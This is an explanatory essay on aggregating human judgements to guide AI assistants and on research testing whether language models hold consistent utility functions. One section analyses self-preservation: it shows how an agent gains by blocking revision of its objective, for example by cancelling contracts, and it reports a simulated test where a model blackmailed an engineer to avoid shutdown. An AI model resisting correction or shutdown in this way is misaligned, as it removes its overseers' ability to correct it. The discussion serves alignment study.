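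Drexler discusses a related problem with AI advisers. Suppose a plan is worth 10 to a client if she follows it. An honest description has a 50% chance of persuading her, and an exaggerated one has a 90% chance. An adviser that maximises expected value will exaggerate, because that raises it from 5 to 9. Drexler would instead have developers judge advice by its value if the client follows it, which is 10 either way, so the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating. He also suggests that the adviser offer several options with different costs, benefits and risks, and let her choose. But he warns that competition may favour advisers whose advice is appealing rather than good. Companies that choose approval models by how few customer requests they block would create a similar incentive.

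To guard against harmful plans, he proposes having other AI systems of comparable ability criticise and monitor them. This should catch many plans that a single approval model would miss, as long as the critics don't share its mistakes. They may well share some if developers train all the systems on the same books and news reports.

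## What happens when the judgements are revised piece by piece?

Developers usually decide how an assistant should behave piece by piece. They correct an answer one week and rewrite a rule the next, often after asking different people. Suppose three reviewers vote on three linked questions to decide what an assistant should do about a user who may be in danger.

| | The user is at risk | If at risk, alert someone | Alert someone |
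|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Reviewer 2 | yes | no | no |
| Reviewer 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each reviewer is consistent. Reviewer 2 thinks the user is in danger but would respect her privacy, and Reviewer 3 accepts the rule but doesn't think she is in danger. Yet majorities hold that the user is in danger, that the assistant should alert someone if she is, and that it shouldn't alert anyone.

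### Linked questions, separate votes

Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002) show in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that it can arise whenever a group votes on logically connected questions. In one of their examples, three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the guard works and everyone can bear the loss. Each employee doubts a different condition, so all three vote against the sacrifice. But each condition has a two-to-one majority, so if the group votes on the conditions and draws its conclusion from the results, it makes a sacrifice that every member opposes.

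A better voting procedure can't solve the problem in general. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can meet three conditions and always give a group complete and consistent judgements. The conditions are that it accepts any combination of individually consistent views, counts everyone's views equally, and treats all propositions alike, so that two propositions with the same supporters get the same verdict.

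The three reviewers show why. Two of them accept that the user is at risk, two accept the rule "if she is at risk, alert someone", and two accept that the assistant should not alert anyone. A procedure that treats people alike and propositions alike must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting all three produces the contradiction in the table. Rejecting all three is also contradictory, because in logic, denying the rule means claiming that she is at risk and that the assistant should not alert anyone, both of which the group would have rejected.

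This resembles Arrow's theorem about combining rankings, and groups can escape it in similar ways, by giving something up. They can let one person decide, as company directors often do. They can hope that opinions follow a pattern in which the reviewers can be lined up so that, on every question, the yes votes are all at one end. A majority will then always agree with the reviewer in the middle, whose judgements are consistent. Or they can demand more than a simple majority. With k questions, accepting only what more than (k − 1)/k of the group supports prevents contradictions. For three questions this means more than two-thirds, and the reviewers would then have no collective view on anything. For ten questions it means more than 90%. List and Pettit think this rule would leave most groups unable to get anything done.

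The remaining option is to treat some questions as premises and infer the answers to the rest. Courts can do this because legal doctrine determines which questions are the premises, but the reviewers have no such doctrine. One reviewer may be more certain about the danger than about any rule. Another may be so sure that an assistant should never contact outsiders that she rejects anything that implies otherwise.

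### When the order decides

In practice, the question that comes up first often becomes the premise for later ones. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2002) studies groups that take questions one at a time. They follow the majority on each question unless their earlier decisions already imply an answer, in which case they accept that answer. Their decisions never contradict each other, but can depend on the order of the questions.

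| Decided by vote | What the reviewers must then conclude |
|---|---|
| The user is at risk; the rule holds | Alert someone |
| The user is at risk; don't alert anyone | The rule is wrong |
| The rule holds; don't alert anyone | The user is not at risk |

In every row, two of the three reviewers reject the forced conclusion. The last row is the most worrying, because the group settles a factual question about a person's safety by reasoning backwards from a policy and a decision not to act.

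List's example is a government of three members. Each wants to increase spending on a different two of education, health and defence. They all agree that increasing all three would require higher taxes, which none of them wants. If they vote on taxes first, they rule out an increase, approve more money for education and health, and must then refuse it for defence. If they vote on spending first, they approve all three increases and must then raise taxes.

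List proves that considering propositions in different orders can lead to opposite answers on one of them exactly when the initial views imply both that proposition and its denial. The order therefore can't change a consistent individual's answers, but it can change a group's even when every member is consistent. This is because no procedure that weighs people equally, accepts any consistent individual views and always reaches an answer can guarantee the same result in every order.

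This gives power to whoever sets the agenda, and gives voters a reason to lie. Suppose the reviewers vote on the risk, then the rule, then the alert. If Reviewer 2 votes honestly, the group has to alert someone, which she opposes. If she falsely votes that the user is not at risk, she and Reviewer 3 outvote Reviewer 1 on that question. Nothing then forces an alert, so the majority that opposes an alert prevails.

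People can also be inconsistent without noticing. List imagines someone who finds it plausible that young people should be free to plan their own lives, and that if so, compulsory national service is unjustifiable. He also finds it plausible that national service reduces crime, and that if so, it is justifiable. He will conclude that national service is unjustifiable if he starts with freedom, and justifiable if he starts with crime. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, use the same model to explain framing effects, in which people's choices depend on how a problem is presented. Developers who ask annotators a series of linked questions could vary the order to see whether the answers change.

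There are reasons to let earlier judgements constrain later ones, even if doing so may look arbitrary. A government that keeps reversing itself loses credibility, and some decisions are hard to undo. If the newest judgement took priority instead, and the group revised older ones to fit, the assistant's behaviour would depend on whoever spoke last.

### Deciding by precedent

Courts that follow precedent have turned this kind of path dependence into a method. The philosopher John Horty has modelled how they do it, and *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) gives a worked example about trade secrets. Each case has a list of factors, some favouring the plaintiff and some the defendant. The judge chooses a winner and gives as her reason the factors on the winning side that she thinks outweigh all those on the other side.

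In the first case, the defendant obtained a secret by deceiving the plaintiff, who had taken measures to protect it. Two factors favour the defendant: the information was available elsewhere, and the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders. The judge finds for the plaintiff because of the deception, which commits later courts to the view that deception outweighs both of the defendant's factors. In the second case, the defendant bribed an employee, and the same two factors favour him. He wins because of the disclosure, so disclosure outweighs bribery.

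A new decision is allowed if it keeps the whole set of cases consistent. Suppose a third defendant used deception, the plaintiff had protected the secret, and the information was available elsewhere. The court must find for the plaintiff. A decision for the defendant would mean that availability outweighs deception, and the first case established the opposite. Suppose a fourth defendant used bribery, but anyone could have worked out the secret by taking the product apart. No earlier case compares these two factors, so the court may decide either way, and its decision will bind later courts.

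The reason a judge chooses determines which later cases her decision binds. If the first judge had relied on both the deception and the protective measures, her decision would not bind a court dealing with a plaintiff who had left the secret unprotected.

The decided cases amount to an incomplete ranking of reasons, and courts fill its gaps only when a real dispute requires it. The method is attractive for AI because nobody has to write a complete objective in advance. The seminar report *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) summarises a project by Ilaria Canavotto, Horty and Eric Pacuit to build up norms for machines in this way, with a robot childminder as a possible application. Suppose a parent has asked the robot not to disturb her at night, but decides that it should wake her when her child has a fever. In later cases a fever will outweigh her request,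 but the robot will still have no ruling on nightmares. In a talk on the approach, *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (2023), Canavotto calls it a hybrid way of acquiring and representing knowledge.

If 65 annotators favour one answer and 35 the other, all 100 votes influence a reward model trained on them. Under precedent, the first decision settles the matter, and later decision-makers who disagree have to point to a relevant difference between the cases. This keeps the assistant's behaviour stable, but an early mistake can last a long time.

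### When the past cases already conflict

The consistency test stops working once two past cases contradict each other, because no new decision can make the whole set consistent. Any large collection of human judgements will contain such conflicts. A natural fix is to require only that a new decision add no further conflict. Suppose another court has ruled that disclosure outweighs deception, contradicting the first case. Later courts may rank those two factors either way, but they must still rank deception above the availability of the information, since no court has disputed that.

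In *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, Canavotto explores a generalisation of this kind, which Horty had suggested. She shows that courts can still derive consistent obligations from an inconsistent set of cases. In ordinary logic, a contradiction implies everything, but here a conflict over one pair of reasons does not make the other rulings useless.

Courts also rank precedents by who decided them and when. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) presents a formal model of this based on the civil courts of England and Wales, where the decisions of higher courts bind lower ones. A precedent loses its force if a court with the power to overrule it later does so, or if the court that decided it overlooked a precedent it should have followed.

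In their example, the High Court has a new case with three relevant precedents. The Supreme Court decided the first for the plaintiff but later overruled itself in a similar case. The Court of Appeal overlooked that ruling when it decided the second for the plaintiff, and it later decided the third for the defendant. Under the model's definitions, neither precedent for the plaintiff still counts, so the High Court should find for the defendant, even though counting precedents would favour the plaintiff.

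Developers could rank human judgements the way legal systems rank courts. A public panel's ruling might override an individual annotator's, and a later panel might overrule an earlier one. Di Florio and colleagues identify conditions under which court rank and date always produce a clear answer. But a developer would have to create an equivalent of the recognised supreme court that a legal system already has, and persuade people to accept its rulings.

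*The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge*, by Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray, describes another method, which weighs conflicting precedents as evidence. It learns from data how reliable each precedent is, then combines them into a decision and a confidence score. Suppose one precedent, reliable 80% of the time, favours the defendant, and two others, each reliable 60% of the time, favour the plaintiff. If their errors are independent and both outcomes were equally likely to begin with, the odds are 4 to 2.25 for the defendant, a probability of about 64%. This method suits cases where past judges were trying to find the same right answer and sometimes failed. If they disagreed because they had different values, "reliability" only measures how often a precedent agrees with the decisions in the data.

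### Adjusting principles and cases to each other

Under precedent, people keep old cases and fit new ones to them. In reflective equilibrium, a method that the philosopher John Rawls named in 1971, they may revise either. They begin with judgements about particular cases, made calmly and without a personal stake, and look for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, they give up whichever seems less credible, and continue until the principles and judgements agree. For example, someone may start with the principle that whatever the majority wants is just, then notice that it would let a majority suppress a minority's religion. If she is more certain that this would be wrong than she is of the principle, she should revise the principle.

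Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, recommends a broader version of the method for language models. This version also draws on background theories, such as findings from psychology and economics, whose support shouldn't depend on the moral judgements they are used to test. The three reviewers could ask for evidence about the effects of alerts. If they found that users in danger stop asking for help once they know the assistant may contact somebody, Reviewers 1 and 3 might limit the rule to emergencies.

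The order of the questions then matters less, because no answer is final. But a group can still reach more than one equilibrium. The reviewers can restore consistency by accepting the alert, dropping the rule or deciding that the user is safe, and more reflection may leave them divided among all three. Brophy replies that we can compare rival equilibria as scientists compare theories, by how much they explain, how simple they are and how well they fit the facts. This comparison would count against deciding that the user is safe if the evidence suggests otherwise, but it helps less in deciding whether her safety or her privacy matters more.

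Critics have also complained that the method only makes people's existing prejudices more consistent. Brophy answers that people should discard judgements made in haste or out of self-interest, and that independent evidence can overturn even strong intuitions. This answer works best for prejudices that rest on false beliefs. A group that cares less about outsiders could reach a stable equilibrium without making a factual mistake.

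Philosophers have built formal models of this process since 2021. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe models that combine logic with optimisation, models that add chance, and simulations of whether the members of a group converge. They consider all of these too simple for use in machine learning, and instead propose using a trained language model to measure how well a whole set of answers fits together.

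### Searching for the most coherent answers

A language model can estimate how likely each answer is, given the answers to other questions. Qiu and colleagues define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability, so a set is coherent if each answer is easy to predict from the rest. (Coherence in decision theory is a different property, which concerns the axioms of expected utility.) In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% put either mustard or some other sauce on burgers, and either ketchup or some other sauce on fries, with 17.5% of people choosing each of the four combinations.

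If we choose a sauce for each food separately, mayonnaise loses both times, with 30% against 35% each for ketchup and mustard. We might then choose mustard for burgers and ketchup for fries, although only 17.5% of people do both. The most coherent choice is mayonnaise for both. Separate decisions can produce a combination that few people hold, as the separate votes did for the three reviewers.

Qiu and colleagues look for coherent sets of answers by starting with any set, then repeatedly picking a question at random and drawing a new answer to it given all the others. They show that debate between two copies of a model, in which each rewrites its argument in response to the other's, is a version of this procedure with only two questions. Related methods have made language models as accurate as ones trained on correct answers, without using any human labels for the task.

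But revising one answer at a time can get stuck. To get from mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries to mayonnaise on both, the procedure has to pass through a combination that almost nobody chooses, such as mayonnaise on burgers with ketchup on fries. If each mixed combination has a probability of 0.1%, a new draw for the burger will produce mayonnaise only about 0.3% of the time. After that, a new draw for the fries will nearly always produce mayonnaise too. If mixed combinations are impossible, the procedure never reaches mayonnaise on both. Qiu and colleagues prove that it eventually draws sets of answers with the right frequencies as long as no part of the space is cut off in this way, but this can take a very long time. When they pushed hard for the most coherent answers, the procedure tended to settle on a narrow set too early, so they recommend pushing moderately and stopping early.

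Coherent answers can also be wrong. Qiu and colleagues prove a minimum accuracy for developers who combine coherence with some correct labels. This minimum depends on the probability the original model assigns to the full set of correct answers, measured in bits, where each extra bit halves the probability. With 10,000 labelled answers and 95% confidence, the guaranteed accuracy is about 80% if the correct answers take 100 bits and about 37% if they take 1,000.

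The guarantee assumes that one set of answers is correct. This is usually true for factual questions, and in preliminary experiments coherence tracked truthfulness better than an AI judge did. When the question is whether to alert someone, the method would find the position that best fits the patterns in the model's training text. If those patterns include a common prejudice, making the answers more coherent may spread it to more of them.

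### Paying for a change of mind

Revising an agent's objective can make it lose money even if the objective is consistent at every moment. Suppose an agent has B and 100 in cash, and prefers A. It pays 1 to swap B for A. Its developers then revise its objective so that it prefers B, and it pays 1 to swap back, leaving it with B and 98. Its preferences were never cyclic, unlike those of the car buyer in the static money pump, but it lost 2 because they changed between trades.

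The same trades can be sensible if the agent is learning. Suppose it wants whatever works best, and thinks A is equally likely to be 10 better than B or 10 worse. It pays 1 to try A. If A is better, it keeps A and gains 9. If A is worse, it pays 1 to return to B and loses 2 in total. On average it gains 3.5, so trying A is worthwhile despite the possible loss.

An agent that is learning can't predict which way its mind will change. Before the trial, it gives A a 50% chance of being better than B. Afterwards it will be nearly certain which is better, but its possible future estimates still average 50%. If it knew that tomorrow's evidence would favour B, it should favour B today. So an agent wastes money if it pays for A knowing that it will soon pay to get B back, unless having A in the meantime is worth at least 2 to it. If it doesn't see the change coming, it has been unlucky rather than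 irrational.

Some revisions to an AI trained on human judgements will reflect chance in who was asked, rather than learning or a real change of values. Suppose the public is split 53 to 47 on a rule, about as evenly as participants were on one of the hard kidney cases. Each month the developers ask a new random panel and follow its majority. With panels of three, two successive panels will disagree about half the time, even though nobody has changed their mind. With 101 members they will disagree about 40% of the time, and with 1,001 members about 6%. Each reversal requires more training, and users have to get used to a different assistant.

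Developers could avoid most of these reversals by changing a rule only if, say, 60% of a panel wants the change. The first panel's decision would then survive even if the public slightly preferred the alternative, so the outcome would again depend on the order of events. This seems reasonable when opinion is nearly even, since either version will displease almost the same number of people. It is harder to defend when the old rule does serious harm to a minority.

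### Why an agent might resist revision

An agent that foresees a revision will judge it by its current objective. Suppose the agent that prefers A values it at 5 more than B, and knows that its developers plan to make it prefer B. If it lets the revision happen, it does best to keep B and avoid paying for two swaps. But if it can block the revision for 2, it can swap B for A for 1, keep A, and come out 2 ahead by its current objective, though the developers would see this as interference.

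The clinic's scheduling system would have a similar reason to prevent correction. It counts only treatment hours and assigns 99 of the clinic's 100 weekly hours to treatment. If the manager corrects it to value cleaning too, it will assign only 50. By its current objective, that is a loss of 49 hours a week, or 490 over ten weeks. If it could prevent the correction by giving up 20 treatment hours, it would gain 470 overall. Even an ordinary step could do this, such as cancelling the cleaners' contract so that the old schedule becomes hard to change.

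This reasoning applies only if the agent's objective covers what happens after the revision. If the scheduling system's objective covered only this week, it would have no reason to resist a correction next week. The reason to resist can also disappear while the system is unsure of its objective, as in an assistance game, but it returns once the system becomes certain.

Designers might give the agent credit for accepting revision. If the scheduling system received credit for exactly 49 hours in each week after a correction, it would have no reason to prevent one. With credit for 60 hours, it would try to provoke a correction, and with credit for 40 it would still resist. The right amount changes whenever the clinic's circumstances do, so somebody would have to keep recalculating it.

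An assistant trained on human judgements may have no explicit objective, and so no such calculation to make, but it could still have learned the behaviour. Brophy describes a May 2025 test in which Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The scenario was a simulation designed to put the model under pressure, so it shows that the model could act this way, but not how often it would in ordinary use. It also doesn't show whether the model was protecting a stable goal or producing what seemed a likely next step in such a story.

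### Amending a written constitution

Companies also use written principles to steer their models. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles called a constitution. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. Such documents make revisions easier to follow, since anyone can compare the old clause with the new one.

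Brophy objected in 2025 that the principles shaped the model's answers but difficult cases did not change the principles. He allowed that the model might interpret them flexibly, much as the US Supreme Court can reinterpret the Constitution without amending it. This fairly describes what happens within a training run, but between runs a company can rewrite its document whenever it likes. Brophy would want it to do so through a regular process in which hard cases and outside evidence count as reasons to amend a principle, which he thinks would make the result more legitimate.

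Amending one clause at a time brings back the reviewers' problem. "The user is at risk", "if she is at risk, alert someone" and "don't alert anyone" can't all hold, but any two of them can. A developer who compares a new clause with each old one separately would miss the conflict. A document with 50 clauses has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three. Many conflicts also depend on the facts. A duty to protect users and a duty to keep their secrets are compatible until someone in danger asks the assistant not to tell anybody.

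When clauses in a constitution conflict, the model has to prioritize one of them. If the constitution doesn't rank its clauses, whichever examples were more common in training will determine the priority. Developers could instead record a ruling, and the reason for it, for each conflict they discover and use these rulings as precedents. The precedents would supplement the constitution's general principles with priorities that its drafters didn't foresee.

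After developers revise the text, they have to train the model on it. A court can overrule one case and leave the rest alone, but training a language model on one kind of question can change its answers to others, because the same parameters produce all of them. Qiu and colleagues treat fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, as roughly equivalent to updating on evidence. In the sauce example, with no information about a person, a model assigns a 30% chance that she puts mayonnaise on her fries. If developers fine-tune it on the fact that she puts mustard on her burgers, that chance drops almost to zero, even though none of the training was about fries.

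Developers often want this. If they correct an overconfident answer about one medicine, they hope the model will be more careful about others. But the same mechanism could also cause changes they never intended. Suppose they train an assistant to stop adding warnings about one safe medicine because users find them annoying. In the text the model first learned from, people who leave out warnings about one medicine may also leave them out about others. The assistant could then become less careful about dangerous medicines too, even if every new training example was correct.

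Developers can look for such effects by running the revised model on old cases, including ones that seem unrelated to the revision. In another contribution to the seminar report edited by Ciabattoni and colleagues, Mehdi Dastani describes a way to revise norms by using records of agents' behaviour to check how well the new norms separate adequate behaviour from inadequate. For an assistant, the old cases would be past questions with verdicts that people have already accepted. If the new model answers one of them differently, the developers have to decide whether the old verdict was a mistake or the new answer is a side effect, and the people who gave the old verdict may disagree with their decision.

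## Do trained models end up with one utility function anyway?

Nobody writes a utility function for an assistant trained on many people's judgements, but training could still leave it with one. To find out whether its answers fit a single ranking, researchers have to collect thousands of its choices and check whether one set of utilities can account for them. Rerunning the assistant on old cases only shows whether particular answers have changed.

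### Fitting utilities to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed language models pairs of outcomes drawn from 500 short descriptions, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. For most experiments they asked about each pair ten times in each order, because a model's answers can vary between attempts.

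They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which measures how much its utility varies between occasions. The chance of choosing X over Y is

P(X over Y) = Φ((μ(X) − μ(Y)) / √(σ²(X) + σ²(Y)))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. If X averages 2, Y averages 1 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose X 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, the figure drops to 69%. (The Bradley–Terry model behind most reward models gives each option a score but no variance of its own.)

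Researchers can check how well the fitted utilities describe the model's choices in two ways. They can leave some pairs out of the fitting and count how often the utilities predict the model's choices on those pairs. Guessing would be right half the time. They can also pick three outcomes at random and see whether the model's choices among them form a cycle. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

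"Preference" here means only a pattern in what a model chooses, so passing both checks doesn't show that a model has values in any deeper sense. A model that always chose the outcome with the longer description would pass both perfectly.

### Larger models are more consistent

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test were more decisive, and a single set of utilities predicted their held-out choices better. Preference cycles were also rarer in these models, falling below 1% for the largest.

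The larger models also came closer to maximising expected utility. Their utility for a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was closer to the average utility of its prizes. In another test, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, in their own words. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time. That is far better than chance if there are many paintings, but the utilities didn't predict a large minority of the answers.

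Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activations with a linear formula, and more accurately for larger models. So information about the ranking is present inside the model while it reads a description. It would take a different kind of test to find out whether the model uses that information in tasks other than answering questions about outcomes.

### Preferences that don't work as incentives

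Zhou and Ackerman ran such a test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first repeated the fitting with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals, and adopting political policies. This gave 28 sets of utilities, which predicted between 88.9% and 100% of held-out choices, with a mean of 94.4%.

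A simple rule would predict many of the choices, because the models almost always preferred to save more lives within a given religion, nationality or species. The policy choices didn't involve numbers of lives, and mean accuracy on them was 92.1%, the lowest of the four but still high.

The researchers then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model wrote one entry for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the two entries without seeing the outcomes. The table gives the results for this comparison and four others, leaving out ties.

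| First prompt | Second prompt | Judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Outcome the model ranks high | Funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% |
| Plea to make a great effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class" at the task | "You are skilled" at it | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause | No cause mentioned | 40.5% |

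The first two figures are indistinguishable from chance. Larger gaps in utility made no difference, and neither did letting the models reason before writing their essays. The result of asking the models to make an effort shows that they could have written better and that the judges would have noticed.

The models may have preferred one outcome and still worked equally hard for either, as a surgeon can prefer saving her friend to saving a stranger and still operate on both with the same care. But an agent that maximised its utility would use whatever ability it had in reserve to bring about the outcome it preferred, and these models didn't. They may not have believed that the sponsor existed, but they were not simply ignoring the stakes, because they wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful causes because developers had probably trained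 the models to avoid them, and this training may affect behaviour in a way that a mild preference between two charities does not.

The result is about effort, and preferences may matter more when a model gives advice. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and their refusals, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. An assistant could therefore steer thousands of users towards a charity it prefers, even if it works no harder on tasks that benefit that charity.

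### Choosing between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used a narrower set of choices. They asked 12 models to choose between pairs of investment portfolios by answering with a single letter. Each portfolio was described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. For the seven open models, the researchers could measure the strength of a preference directly from the scores the model gave to each letter before it answered. In most tests, they averaged over both orders of the options.

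Every model passed the test of preferring a portfolio with higher return and lower risk. Four models never violated transitivity, and the least consistent, Claude 4.5 Haiku, satisfied it 85.7% of the time.

The choices also fitted a simple utility function, the expected return minus β times the average squared return, where a larger β means more risk aversion. All 12 models were risk-averse, but β ranged from 0.0031 to 0.0114. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%. At the lowest β, their utilities are 4.6 and 6.9, so the model chooses the riskier one. At the highest β, they are 3.6 and −1.4, so it chooses the safer one. If a client asks for a recommendation without saying how much risk she wants, the portfolio she gets will depend on which company's model she asks.

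The models did much worse on independence of irrelevant alternatives. In studies of individual choice, this means that adding a third option shouldn't change the odds between the first two. (Arrow's condition of the same name is about group rankings.) Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio that was worse than both existing ones and scored each model from 0 to 1, where 1 means the odds didn't change. Scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for the smaller Llama 3.1. A score of 0.122 corresponds to the odds changing about 15-fold, enough to turn an even choice into 94 to 6. At 0.920, an even choice would become 54 to 46.

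Such a shift matters most when the model was nearly indifferent. If it strongly preferred one portfolio, it will usually still choose it, so its ranking can stay the same even when the strength of its preferences changes. But utilities fitted to pairs of options may then poorly predict choices among more than two options, which real decisions often involve.

### One ordering or several?

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests the single ranking more strictly. Seven open models compared 50 items in each of four sets: which joke is funnier, which city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The last set comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected human answers to the same dilemmas.

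A cycle is an extreme kind of inconsistency, and the test also detects milder ones. Suppose a model chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. If it has a fixed score for each item and the same kind of random noise affects every item, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time, because A's score exceeds C's by more than it exceeds B's. If it chooses A over C only 60% of the time, there is no cycle, since A still beats C, but the percentages are inconsistent with fixed scores and that kind of noise.

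The researchers measured the average size of such shortfalls and compared it with what a single noisy ordering would produce. They rejected the single ordering for nearly every combination of model and dataset. Some inconsistencies were outright cycles, as when GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

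The excess was often small. When the researchers repeated the test with the wording and order fixed, the excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations to about 9 for OLMo 3 on the Moral Machine. With this many comparisons, even a tiny departure from a single ordering can be statistically significant.

The test is also limited because it assumes that the noise is the same for every item. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with variances of 3.9, 0.1 and 0.1. By the formula in *Utility Engineering*, the model chooses A over B 69% of the time, B over C 99% of the time, and A over C only 84% of the time. These choices fail the test by 15 percentage points, even though they are all based on a single ranking. But unequal variances can't explain a true cycle, because under that formula the model chooses the outcome with the higher average utility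 more than half the time.

If a model instead switches between consistent orderings, as the researchers suggest, a mixture of orderings should fit its choices better. In their mixture, each choice is made by picking an ordering at random and then following it, with some noise. They summarised the number of orderings as an effective count, which gives less weight to rare ones. For people's answers to the Moral Machine, they found three orderings, with shares of 59%, 26% and 15%. This gives an effective count of 2.57, compared with 3 if the orderings were equally common. The table shows the counts, with asterisks where the fitting did not settle on a reliable answer.

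| | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

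The researchers allowed at most five orderings. On artificial data, the method reliably recovered up to four orderings but did worse with five, so we should not take figures close to 5 literally. In most cases, the mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering did, with the largest gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine.

A model can produce several orderings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver as the third-largest city in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. City size is a matter of fact, and the model seems to have conflicting information about Denver and to use different parts of it on different occasions.

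A mixture doesn't explain everything either. Gemma 4 needed only one ordering for the Moral Machine but still failed the test for a single ordering there, so it must be inconsistent in some other way. The researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish several orderings from noise that affects related items together, and that they have no independent evidence, such as from the models' reasoning, that the orderings are real.

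### What wording and option order explain

The order of the options explains many of the close choices. When Buchanan and Foster offered two identical portfolios, nine of the 12 models put over 95% of their probability, on average, on one of the two letters. Mazeika and colleagues found that, without a clear preference, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a tie. Counting these answers as an even split made the fitted utilities more accurate for many models, which supports their interpretation.

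A model might also pick the same letter in both orders because it can't compare the options. Researchers could check by improving one option slightly. An indifferent model should then prefer the improved option, but a model that can't compare the two might not. Without this check, averaging over the two orders counts an unranked pair as a tie.

Wording seems to matter less, at least for GPT-4o and its smaller version, the two models on which Mazeika and colleagues checked this. The utilities stayed highly correlated when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put a long software task before the question. Even with a high correlation across hundreds of outcomes, the order of outcomes with similar utility can still change.

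*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* reports that inconsistencies remain when wording and order are both held fixed, so they can't come only from mixing answers to different prompts. But fixing the order doesn't remove a model's bias towards the first option, and that bias can produce violations. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, being listed first adds 0.8, and the fixed order is C, A, B. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the model chooses A over B 86% of the time, B over C 55% of the time, and A over C only 77% of the time, when it should be at least 86%. Averaging the two orders would cancel a constant bias, and the main test did combine both orders, but it also combined four wordings. A cleaner test would keep one wording and average the two orders. The mixture counts also come from the combined data, so some of the orderings may be responses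 to particular prompts.

### How one ranking can fit and still fail

A ranking can predict most of a model's choices even if its errors follow a pattern. The 136 policies in Zhou and Ackerman's study form 9,180 pairs. If the ranking fails on 7.9% of them, as it did on the held-out pairs, it gets about 725 wrong. Its accuracy would be the same whether those errors were random slips between policies of nearly equal utility or all involved a few policies that the model judges by a different standard.

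Accuracy also doesn't measure how often a model departs from its usual choice. Suppose a model follows one ranking in 80% of conversations and the exact reverse in the other 20%. A utility function that predicts the model's more frequent choice would be 100% accurate, even though one user in five would see the opposite preferences. Zhou and Ackerman would not have seen the minority ranking, because they set the models to give their most probable answer every time. The study that found the mixtures sampled answers with the models' usual degree of randomness, which is closer to what users encounter.

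The models and questions differ as well. The mixture study used models with at most 35 billion parameters, while Mazeika and colleagues included much larger ones and found that consistency rises with scale. Larger models might need fewer orderings, but model size alone doesn't explain the counts in the table, since Gemma 4 needed one ordering for the Moral Machine and three for jokes. Buchanan and Foster's portfolios vary in only two numbers, which makes it easy to follow a consistent rule. Choosing between a pregnant woman and a doctor involves considerations that have no common scale.

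The evidence best supports an intermediate view, in which a model has a dominant ranking in many domains that predicts its clear-cut choices well, but its close choices depend on the position of the options, the other options available, or which of several standards it applies. None of the four studies shows a model pursuing its fitted utility across different kinds of task, and Zhou and Ackerman found that the models they tested did not.

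### If there is one function

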